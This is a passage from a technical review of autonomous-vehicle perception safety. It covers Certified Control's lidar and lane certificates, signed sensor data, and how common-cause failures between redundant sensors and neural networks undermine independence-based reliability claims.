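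This is an engineering judgement, and nobody has proved that the three properties conflict. Buerkle and colleagues' lidar monitor fits the argument fairly well, because it needed two neural networks to keep both misses and false detections low. Depth Clustering is a partial counterexample, but Bansal and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the noise filter, and snow is a main reason for having one.

### How a certificate works

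Certified Control replaces the monitor's perception with a certificate, which the planner's side assembles afresh in each driving cycle:

1. The lidar attaches a cryptographic signature to its readings, so that any later change is detectable.
2. The planner's software, which may include neural networks, filters out snow and selects readings along the lane ahead.
3. It sends the monitor the selected readings, the proposed action and a few figures that explain how to interpret the readings.
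4. The monitor checks the signatures. It then checks that every reading lies beyond the stopping distance, that the readings reach all the edges of the lane, and that no gap between them is too wide.
5. If a check fails, the monitor brakes.

A lidar reading suits this purpose because it has a direct physical meaning. If a pulse returned from a surface 120 m away, nothing solid blocked its path to that surface. A dense enough set of such paths shows that no large object stands in the area they cross.

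Selecting the readings is much harder than checking them. To recognise snow, the planner's filter counts the neighbours around each point and discards points that have unusually few, which means searching the whole point cloud. The monitor only compares each selected reading with the next one in its row. The comparison does not depend on why the planner's software discarded the other readings.

### Why leaving readings out cannot hide an obstacle

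The monitor projects the readings onto an imaginary upright rectangle that spans the lane at the stopping distance $D$. A reading at forward distance $x$ and sideways position $y$ lands at

$$y' = \frac{D}{x}\,y$$

An obstacle of width $w$ at distance $x$ therefore blocks a strip of width $wD/x$ on the rectangle. The strip is at least as wide as the obstacle, because the obstacle is no farther away than the rectangle.

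Let $g$ be the widest gap the monitor permits between neighbouring readings in a row. If the readings reach both edges of the lane, any stretch of the lane longer than $g$ contains at least one reading. An obstacle wider than $g$ therefore blocks at least one selected line in every row that crosses it. The reading on a blocked line comes from the obstacle, so it is too close and fails the distance check.

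In the motorway example, the car needs about 101 m to stop. Suppose $g$ is 0.3 m and every neural network misses a stopped car at that distance. The stopped car is 1.8 m wide, so it blocks at least six lines in each row. If the certificate includes the readings from those lines, they fail the distance check. If it omits them, there is a gap of at least 1.8 m. The monitor rejects the certificate in both cases.

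The vertical limit should be the spacing between rows plus twice the distance a point may sit above or below its row's stated height. Jackson and colleagues add this distance only once, but neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. With rows 0.30 m apart and a permitted deviation of 0.05 m, the monitor can rule out only obstacles taller than 0.40 m, not 0.35 m.

The lines also fan out from the lidar, so they cover less of the lane close to the car. If the lidar is 2 m above the road and the rectangle's lower edge touches the road 101 m ahead, the lowest line is 1 m above the road at 50 m. A 0.5 m tall box that falls off a lorry there lies below every line. A box that was already on the road is less of a problem, because the certificate would have failed when the box first came within the stopping distance. The lines also cover only half the width of the lane at 50 m, so someone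 could step into the uncovered part.

### The race-car tests and the proof

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model race car with a real lidar. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The filter removed the confetti points, and the monitor accepted the remaining readings because they still covered the lane. They then altered the filter to delete thin obstacles too, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. This left gaps in the readings, so the monitor rejected the certificate. They reported no error rates, so these tests show only that the design can work. Because the car could not measure its own speed accurately, the monitor always assumed top speed.

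The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that builds the certificate. General-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those 2,162 lines, and a real car's perception software would be far larger.

The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the specified checks and always finishes. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check the argument about gaps along a line for 3 to 99 points. The proof covers a slightly different version of the code from the one used on the car. It also assumes that the inputs have the right data types, which Python does not enforce.

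In this prototype, the certificate included the stopping distance and the permitted gaps. A real monitor would have to obtain them from a source it can trust. Otherwise a faulty planner could supply a stopping distance of 5 m and get approval for almost anything.

### Signed sensor data

The lidar prototype did not include signatures, but Jackson and colleagues measured how long they would take. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a secret key shared by the sensor and monitor, and 506 ms with RSA, a widely used public-key method. A certificate for a lane 3.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, with points 0.3 m apart, needs 78 points, so the shared-key method is fast enough.

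In a separate experiment, the researchers signed camera images. The sensor timestamped each image, and the monitor rejected any image more than 0.8 s old. It also stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 s. The researchers wrote four malicious planners, which sent wrong lane lines, altered images, old images or nothing, and the monitor caught all four. A car at 32 m/s travels 26 m in 0.8 s, so the stopping distance would have to include those 26 m.

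The *MIPI Camera Security Framework* now gives the car industry a standard way to protect data from cameras, lidars and radars. It comes from MIPI Alliance, which sets standards for chip connections. The sensor chip attaches a tag that the receiving processor can check. Version 2.0 of the underlying specification, *MIPI CSE*, dates from April 2024 and lets designers choose how often the sensor computes a tag.

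That protection ends at the processor, whereas Certified Control needs it to continue through the planner's software to the monitor. If one tag covers a whole frame, the monitor needs the whole frame to check it, not just a small selection of points. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that signatures cannot reveal a compromised sensor, so the monitor also has to trust the sensor's maker and its software updates.

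### Certificates for lane markings

The lidar certificate assumes that the lane position is correct. If the planner's software has misplaced the lane, the readings may prove that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed another certificate, this one for lane detection.

The planner's evidence contains a camera image, a curve for each lane line, and the settings needed to compare the curves with the image. The monitor first checks that the two curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on US motorways. It then uses conventional image processing to find bright areas and edges, and checks that each curve lies along a marking.

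The researchers tried this on recorded drives with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The monitor caught several lane errors, each of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct lane lines because the paint had faded or other cars were in the way. Each check took about 0.18 s, too slow for a real car. On the race car, the monitor had 325 lines of code, about a third as many as a basic lane detector with no machine learning, but nobody has formally verified the monitor.

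Camera evidence is weaker because a single pixel doesn't measure distance and lane markings are a human convention. A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a painted line. In one such image from a Tesla, the detected lines failed the shape check, but a better-placed reflection could pass. Jackson and colleagues therefore added lidar readings taken along the supposed lines, which had to lie at road level. On the race car, this check caught a strip of tape on a raised platform that looked like a lane line in the camera image. The planner's software still determined road level, and the monitor could not check it.

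### Traffic that moves

The original lidar certificate treats everything ahead as stationary. At 32 m/s it would require 101 m of clear road even behind a car travelling at the same speed, where RSS needs only 43 m. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extend it to moving traffic. The planner's software groups the lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor then makes five checks:

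- The points in each object are close together.
- Their velocities agree.
- Every cell of a grid across the view ahead contains at least one point.
- Points labelled as road are at road level.
- No object is within the stopping distance, given its speed and the car's.

Including the road surface also makes it possible to cover the area close to the car that the earlier certificate left open. The researchers tested scenes in the CARLA simulator with a stationary car and a bicycle crossing the road, modelled on the fatal Uber crash. The monitor classified the bicycle as too close for the car's speed, which would have triggered braking.

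These checks need a three-dimensional velocity for every point. Most lidars measure only distance, and the others also measure speed, but only along the beam. A cyclist crossing the beam at a right angle has almost no speed in that direction, so software would have to estimate the sideways motion from successive scans, and the sensor could not sign that estimate. The monitor would also still have to make an assumption about where the cyclist will go next, as RSS does.

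### Readings that never come back

Guajardo and colleagues state that only the presence of readings should count as evidence, never their absence. This is hard to follow on an open road, because many of the pulses that cross the rectangle will not return even though the road is clear. If the lidar is 2 m above a flat road, a pulse that crosses the rectangle at a height of 1 m does not reach the road until 202 m, and one that crosses at the lidar's own height never reaches it.

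To deal with this, Guajardo and colleagues represent the sky and anything out of range as points at infinite distance. But such a point only means that no pulse came back. *FreeDOM* (2025) notes that this can also happen when a surface reflects too little light, and *A Probabilistic Formulation of LiDAR Mapping with Neural Radiance Fields* (2024) adds that it can happen when the pulse hits a shiny surface at an oblique angle. If the monitor counts missing returns as clear, it can treat a black or mirror-like object as open sky. Otherwise, the car may be unable to produce a certificate on an empty road.

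Even when a reading comes back, it can be wrong. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) describes how a pulse that bounces between surfaces can place a false point behind a mirror-like object. The sensor would sign that point like any other. A lidar beam is also a narrow cone, so it can hit two surfaces at once. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) examines recordings in which the reported distance along one line varied for this reason. If a beam partly hits a thin pole, the sensor might therefore report the distance to the wall behind it.

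### The cost of failing to prove that the road is clear

A certificate monitor brakes when the evidence is inadequate, even if the road is clear. Snow can cause this without any fault in the software. Suppose the lidar's columns are 0.1° apart, or 0.18 m at 101 m, and the monitor permits horizontal gaps of 0.5 m. The certificate remains valid if one reading is lost, but not if two neighbouring readings are. If snowflakes block 5% of the beams at random, and five rows of about 21 readings cover the lane, about one scan in five fails. Combining two scans would reduce the failure rate to roughly one in 1,600, but some of the evidence would be older. Jackson and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over time but did not implement it. Their monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it is less tolerant than the snow example suggests.

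Strict safety requirements also limit recent robot planners. *SCOPE* (2026) lets a robot move only through space that its sensors have already observed to be free. In one simulated scene with several levels, its paths averaged 136 to 153 m, compared with 108 m for a less strict planner. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) builds on Certified Control for robots in tight spaces. Its checker confirms that the robot's whole body avoids obstacles and that the robot can stop inside its goal. An existing planner found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of them passed the check. The paper's own planner, which searches for motions that will pass, produced 61 certified routes. The checker assumes that the map of occupied space leaves out no obstacle, so it guards against planning errors but not against objects that perception missed.

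### Certificates that an object is present

Other researchers have used certificates to confirm that an object is what the network reports, rather than to show that a road is clear. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) worked on three railway signs that differ mainly in the angle of two half-discs. A neural network finds a sign, and a checker measures the shapes and their angle in about 0.7 ms. On generated images, the checker cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3, but also cut correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. The checker does not detect signs the network misses, and its code is unverified.

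*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) then tested the checker in a simulated train. The train already had a rule that stopped it if no signal appeared where one should be. With that rule alone, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe. Adding the checker removed every false detection but lowered the share of safe runs to 63.0%, because the checker sometimes rejected a correctly detected signal. In Certified Control a rejection makes the vehicle brake, but here the train ignored the rejected signal and could run past it.

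*Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) describes a way to check a network's estimate of an object's position and orientation. The estimate passes if a known 3D model of the object, placed as the network proposes, fits the measured points and no other placement would. A half-hidden cap may fit in several ways, in which case the estimate does not pass. The method needs a 3D model of the object in advance, which nobody has for fallen cargo.

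### Certificates compared with a separate detector

A certificate monitor and a geometric detector can use the same lidar, but they respond differently when information is missing.

| Event | Geometric detector | Certificate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Every network misses a stopped car | Finds the car and brakes | Receives no valid certificate and brakes |
| A filter deletes an obstacle's points | Drives on | Finds a gap and brakes |
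| An obstacle returns no pulses | Drives on | Brakes, unless missing returns count as clear |
| A reflection puts a false point beyond an obstacle | Drives on | May accept the point and drive on |
| The planner's software selects poor readings on a clear road | Drives on correctly | Brakes for nothing |

Checking a certificate also requires fewer lidar rows to hit the obstacle. In the earlier example, with rows 0.2° apart, a geometric detector that needed three rows was guaranteed to find a 0.5 m obstacle only within 48 m. One blocked row is enough to invalidate a certificate, so the check is guaranteed to catch the same obstacle within about 143 m, provided that the lidar gets readings from beyond that distance.

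The geometric detector is more practical where stopping is dangerous, because it lets the car continue unless it detects an obstacle. A certificate monitor is better suited to slow vehicles, for which an unnecessary stop does little harm. On a motorway, a bug in the planner could cause this kind of monitor to brake hard in front of other traffic. Giving the planner a second attempt before braking, as *Synergistic Simplex* does, would partly address this problem if there is time.

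A separate detector can also have its own sensor. Pan and colleagues mounted theirs near the ground, partly to cover an area close to the vehicle that the roof lidar misses. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar change to their design, in which the certificate would contain directions instead of readings. The monitor would take readings in those directions with its own lidar, so it would no longer depend on the planner's sensor and would still have no perception software to verify.

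## Common-cause failure across sensors and neural networks

A monitor with its own lidar does not depend on the planner's sensors, but it can still miss the same objects the planner misses. The more often this happens, the less safety the monitor adds.

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and each misses one relevant object in 10,000. Either channel can trigger braking, so the car overlooks an object only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the probabilities multiply:

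$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

The car then overlooks one object in 100 million.

Suppose that one object in 1,000 is hard to detect, perhaps because it is dark and it is raining heavily. Each channel misses 10% of the hard objects and none of the others. Each still misses one object in 10,000 overall, so testing either channel alone would give the same result as before. But both channels miss the same object in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the hard cases, which is one in 100,000 of all objects. That is 1,000 times the rate the product rule predicts, although neither channel influences the other.

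### Why hard cases break the product rule

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a general model of this effect at NASA. They were studying programs that separate teams write for the same task. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, the central idea is a difficulty function $\theta(x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input $x$. If two programs are chosen independently and receive the same random input $X$, then

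$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X))$$

where $E$ is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The squared average is the answer that the product rule gives. A variance is never negative, so under this model independence is the best possible case, and it occurs only if every input is equally hard. In the example above, the average difficulty is $10^{-4}$ and the variance is almost exactly $10^{-5}$, so the variance accounts for nearly all the joint misses.

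Sensors that work on different physical principles can do better, because an encounter that is hard for one may be easy for the other. With separate difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance between two sensors' failures can be negative. For example, if the camera misses objects only in darkness and the lidar only in daytime spray, they never miss the same object. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes such negative dependence as even better than independence.

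But a small overlap is enough to lose most of the benefit. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard for the camera, one in 1,000 is hard for the lidar, and a tenth of the camera's hard encounters are also hard for the lidar. If each sensor independently misses a tenth of the objects in its hard encounters and none elsewhere, both miss one object in a million. That is a hundred times the rate they would have if their hard encounters were independent.

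An average may also hide differences between hard and easy encounters. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the hazards perception misses could form a separate category, with different durations from the easy ones, but their model does not include this possibility.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers often express dependence as a single number called the beta factor, written $\beta$. It is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that disables the other channel too. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$,

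$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

In the example with hard encounters, the lidar misses 10% of the objects that the camera misses. A beta factor of 0.1 therefore gives the same joint miss rate, about one in 100,000.

According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, gives typical ranges for the fraction of a channel's failures that are common-cause. They are 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment such as sensors and valves. Even at 0.005, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 would fail together about once in 2 million, which is fifty times the rate if their failures were independent.

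Engineers rarely measure beta directly. According to Govardhan Rao, the standard has them estimate it from a score based on 37 checklist questions about a system's defences against common causes. The questions are based on long experience with industrial equipment and offer little guidance on how often two neural networks will miss the same object, such as an overturned truck.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

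N-version programming is meant to make software failures independent. Separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a further million tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

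Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some pairs of versions gave no protection. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

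Several programmers had made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong than others. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one version checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of 0°, although 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson do not think the specification caused these errors, because earlier researchers had already used and corrected it.

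Proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The study is limited, because most of the programmers had little professional experience, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and all of them solved one problem. Knight and Leveson also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same test with different wrong answers. Comparing the outputs would have revealed such a failure, but it would not reveal a car that two perception channels both miss, because both would wrongly report that nothing is there.

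Littlewood and colleagues conclude that software diversity can still be expected to improve reliability, but that engineers cannot assume the versions fail independently and have trouble determining how large the improvement is. When they wrote, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers find errors in the requirements. Törngren and colleagues note that US aviation guidance discouraged N-version programming as a primary means of achieving reliability because its effect is hard to quantify.

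Even a single program can avoid repeating a failure if its input changes slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment in which a failed program was rerun on a slightly altered input. The second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Each new camera frame gives a perception network a similar second attempt, which helps after a brief miss but not when the network cannot recognise an object from any angle.

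Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Versions from a single model may share the same mistakes, as the students' versions did.

### Causes that sensors and networks share

Perception channels can fail together for physical reasons, because of shared vehicle equipment, or because of the way engineers trained their networks.

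| Shared cause | How it produces joint misses | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog and snow | They weaken both camera images and lidar returns | Radar |
| Darkness | The camera loses contrast, and so does any second camera | Lidar, radar or a thermal camera |
| Occlusion | A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car | A viewpoint outside the car |
| Dirt and spray | One splash covers sensors that sit close together | Separate mounting and cleaning |
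| Calibration | A wrong mounting angle puts objects from several sensors in the wrong lane | Separate calibration and checks against fixed landmarks |
| Clocks | A wrong timestamp shifts every object along the road | Separate clocks and comparison between them |
| Power | One electrical fault switches off several sensors | Separate supplies |
| Training data | Both networks have seen too few examples of the same thing | Separately collected data |
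| Labelling rules | Both networks learn to ignore what the labellers ignored | Different rules and labellers |
| Pretrained model | Both networks inherit the weaknesses of a common starting point | Different starting points |
| Unlabelled categories | Neither network has learned that a fallen ladder is an object | Geometric detection |

Small equipment errors can cause large position errors. If a camera points half a degree away from its assumed direction, an object 100 m away appears 0.9 m from its true position, about a quarter of a lane's width. In a vehicle moving at 32 m/s, a clock error of 0.1 s shifts the apparent position of a stationary object by 3.2 m. A safety margin can cover bounded errors like these. A power failure is more drastic but easy to detect. A missing object category is harder to handle because the hardware works normally and neither network reports a problem.

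Physical causes also last for different lengths of time. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) treats a low sun, a strong gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object as effects that last a few seconds, during which a sensor is likely to repeat its error from one measurement cycle to the next. General weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the error rate for a whole drive. Both kinds of cause raise the chance that two sensors will be wrong at once.

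Labels can create dependence between sensors that have nothing else in common. The KITTI labels described earlier omitted a visible car that had no lidar points on it. A camera network trained on many such labels would learn to ignore cars that the lidar cannot detect. Testing against the same labels would hide the problem, because an unlabeled object never counts as a miss. Engineers could then record a low joint-miss rate even though both channels overlook the same objects.

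### How often neural networks err together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the overlap between the errors of small image classifiers using the correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images. Berk and colleagues point out that when errors are rare, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that one channel is wrong given that the other is.

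Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied whether the two networks shared the same training images, design and method of setting their starting values.

| Training images for the pair | Correlation, letters | Accuracy, letters | Correlation, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
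| The same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the networks' design or starting values made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation between their failures, but it also made each network less accurate, so the pairs did no better overall. From the published figures, both networks failed on about 6.5% of the letters whether they had learned from the same images or different ones. On the photographs, the joint failure rate rose from about 22% with shared training images to 26% with separate ones. A low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself, because the car's safety depends on how often both channels fail.

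The two networks' errors overlapped most when the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most certain group, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, so both networks made nearly every error. In the least certain group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Mislabelled test images could explain part of this, because two networks that recognised the true letter would both be marked wrong. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two confident networks as proof that they are right.

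The researchers then tried to remove the dependence during training by penalising one network for repeating the other's errors. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Different inputs helped more. In another test, five networks each saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, roughly thirty times the 0.09% expected from their individual error rates if their errors were independent. When five networks saw identical letters, they were all wrong together on about 4% of them, compared with only a few in a million expected under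 independence.

These were simple networks on toy problems, with error rates far too high for a car. Gottschalk and colleagues say the findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Berk (2018) also left a detailed study of error dependence between sensor technologies to future work.

The lidar experiment by Buerkle and colleagues, described earlier, gives a measurement closer to driving. The height rule alone failed to catch 15 of the neural detector's 90 misses, a beta factor of about 0.17. With the monitor's two extra networks, the figure falls to about 0.04. Both methods used the same lidar. A separate sensor might reduce the overlap further, but one mounted near the lidar would have much the same view of a hidden object.

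### The case for two separate perception systems

Mobileye designed its automated car around two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021) describes how each channel senses the whole driving environment, builds its own model of the world and applies RSS to it. The camera channel is primary, and the radar and lidar channel is the backup. This differs from the common arrangement in which a camera identifies an object and radar measures its distance. Berk and colleagues call such sensors complementary rather than redundant, since neither can replace the other.

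Mobileye also argues that separate systems sharply reduce the amount of data needed for validation. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure, so directly testing for at most one missed object in 100 million takes about 300 million encounters. If two channels fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so each only has to reach one miss in 10,000. Showing that takes about 37,000 encounters per channel, including an allowance for running two tests.

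Gottschalk and colleagues applied this saving to fatal accidents in Germany, where they estimate that an average human driver causes at most one death per 250 million km. They assumed that people would expect an automated car to be at least ten times safer and perception could account for at most half of the remaining risk. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of perception would need 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

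Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three to 1.5 million. But if the errors are correlated, the joint failure rate for two equally good channels is approximately

$$p_{\text{system}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

where $p$ is the failure rate of each. For rare failures $p^2$ is tiny, so even a small $\rho$ dominates. A correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100, before the allowance for separate tests. With that allowance, the requirement is 37 billion frames. At the lowest labelling cost, two independent channels would cost about €40 million to test, and two channels with a correlation of 0.01 about €29 billion.

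Whenever the networks kept most of their accuracy, their average correlation was far above 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations in their experiments would cut the required data by at most a factor of ten.

Mobileye's design still reduces risk because cameras and radar have different weaknesses. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the car a hundred times less likely to overlook an object than it would be with one channel. But the two channels' separate test results don't justify claiming a joint failure rate far lower than anyone has observed.

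### From 40 hours to 19 million

Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, calculated how long a car with three identical sensors must drive without errors to show, with 95% probability, that it makes at most one system error in 10 million hours. A system error occurs when at least two sensors make a safety-relevant error in the same 0.05 s measurement cycle.

| Correlation between sensor errors | Error rate each sensor may have | Test driving needed |
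|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | One in about 3,000 hours | 5,900 hours |
| 0.25 | One in about 5.5 million hours | About 11 million hours |
| 1 | One in 10 million hours | 19.2 million hours |

The row for 0.25 shows their model's result for the correlation between networks given different views. At that correlation, three sensors need more than half as much test driving as one.

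The 40-hour figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. A sensor that makes a dangerous error every 20 hours would be unacceptable alone, and three of them are acceptable in the calculation only because their errors would almost never fall in the same twentieth of a second. Real errors often last longer. If each lasted a full second, independent errors would overlap more often, and the test would take about 250 hours. That is still very little driving, so the duration of errors matters much less here than whether they share a cause.

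Berk and colleagues warn that correlations between sensor errors can have large effects even when they are too small to notice. If each sensor makes only one error in 10 million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about 7 million times higher than if their errors were independent. They conclude that the difficulty shifts from testing the sensors to showing that the correlation is low, which is likely to take even more driving.

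### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

To count joint misses, engineers need a reference truth, a reliable record of every object that was really there. Producing one is slow and usually takes people or better sensors. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* whether a reference truth is necessary. Their method uses Bayesian statistics to infer each sensor's reliability from how redundant sensors agree and disagree, so carmakers could learn this from the ordinary driving of a whole fleet.

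*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* later tested the method on real data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to recordings from Waymo's cars. The estimates came close to the true values but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

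Estimating how reliable one sensor is differs from estimating how often two fail together. Consider a million real objects and two channels that each miss 100 of them, with 10 misses in common. The recordings contain these cases:

| Outcome | Objects | Visible in the recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels detect the object | 999,810 | Yes |
| Only the camera channel detects it | 90 | Yes |
| Only the lidar channel detects it | 90 | Yes |
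| Neither detects it | 10 | No |

From the disagreements alone, an engineer would estimate that each channel misses 90 objects in a million. The true figure is 100, so the estimate is only 10% too low. To estimate how many objects both channels miss, the engineer would have to assume how the misses are related. If the engineer assumed they were independent, the estimate would be $90 \times 90 / 999{,}810$, or 0.008. The true number is 10, more than a thousand times higher, and the engineer could not detect the error from the recordings.

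A third channel helps but does not solve the problem. Three channels can produce eight patterns of detection and non-detection, which give seven independent frequencies. If the channels err independently, there are also seven unknowns: a miss rate and a false-detection rate for each channel, and the share of cases in which an object is present. Estimating these unknowns uses all seven frequencies, leaving none for measuring dependence. With more channels, engineers can estimate some forms of dependence, but an object that every channel misses still produces the same outputs as an empty road.

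Detecting joint misses therefore still requires a ground-truth reference that does not share the channels' weaknesses. A surveyed test track, a drone overhead or a second car approaching from another direction can reveal objects that the car's own sensors cannot detect.

### What would justify a claim of independence

Suppose engineers have such a reference and want to show that the lidar channel rarely misses what the camera channel misses. If the camera misses a fraction $p$ of objects and the lidar misses at most a fraction $\beta$ of those, the engineers need about $3/\beta$ camera misses in which the lidar found the object every time. Collecting that many takes

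$$N \approx \frac{3}{\beta\,p}$$

encounters. But $\beta p$ is simply the joint miss rate, so this is the same amount of data that a direct test of the whole car would need. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different statistical route.

The hours depend on how often the car meets an object that it must not miss. At ten such encounters an hour, and with no joint misses during the test, the requirements are:

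| Claim about joint misses, with 95% confidence | Encounters | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| At most one in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 hours |
| At most one in a million | 3 million | 300,000 hours |
| At most one in 100 million, as under independence | 300 million | 30 million hours |

A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than three years to cover 30 million hours, and neither network could change during that time. Reaching 99% confidence would take about 50% more hours. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, which takes 46,000 demands without a failure to demonstrate. Engineers completed a test on that scale for the Sizewell B reactor's primary protection system, but testing for rates thousands of times lower is impractical. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software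 Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

Littlewood and Rushby's method avoids this test only for a channel that might plausibly be perfect, which rules out a neural detector.

Testing in deliberately difficult conditions is faster than waiting for them on the road. In the example at the start of this section, hard encounters make up one in 1,000, so finding 1,000 of them on the road would take about 100,000 hours. On a test track with artificial rain and dark obstacles, engineers could stage 100 a day and finish in ten days. If both channels missed the object in 10 of those 1,000 trials, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate in such conditions is below 1.7%. Multiplying that bound by the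 frequency of hard encounters gives at most 1.7 joint misses per 100,000 encounters.

That figure covers only the conditions the engineers thought to stage, and its accuracy depends on how well they know how often those conditions occur. Data from ordinary driving are still needed to show that joint misses are rare elsewhere. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by confidence, errors remained correlated even among images of similar difficulty, which is a reason for caution.

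A design review can support the claim by removing known common causes, such as a shared clock, power supply or set of labels, but it cannot quantify causes that nobody has identified. After 30,000 hours with a clean record, engineers could claim only that the joint miss rate is no higher than one in 100,000 encounters, far short of the one in 100 million given by the product rule. The same record would support the same claim for a single channel. A second channel makes a clean record much more likely, but it does not shorten the test.

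## What to do when two perception channels disagree

Suppose the lidar channel lists the stopped car on the motorway and the camera channel does not. One of them is wrong, and the automated car cannot check directly which one. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that comparing two different channels can reveal a disagreement but not which channel caused it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how the automated car will respond to a disagreement, and a second channel prevents crashes only if the car acts on its warning.

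### Combination rules and their cost

The simplest rules are to brake if either channel reports an obstacle, or to brake only if both do. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the numbers of objects that the two channels miss and $m_{AB}$ the number that both miss. Let $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_{AB}$ be the same counts for ghost objects. Then

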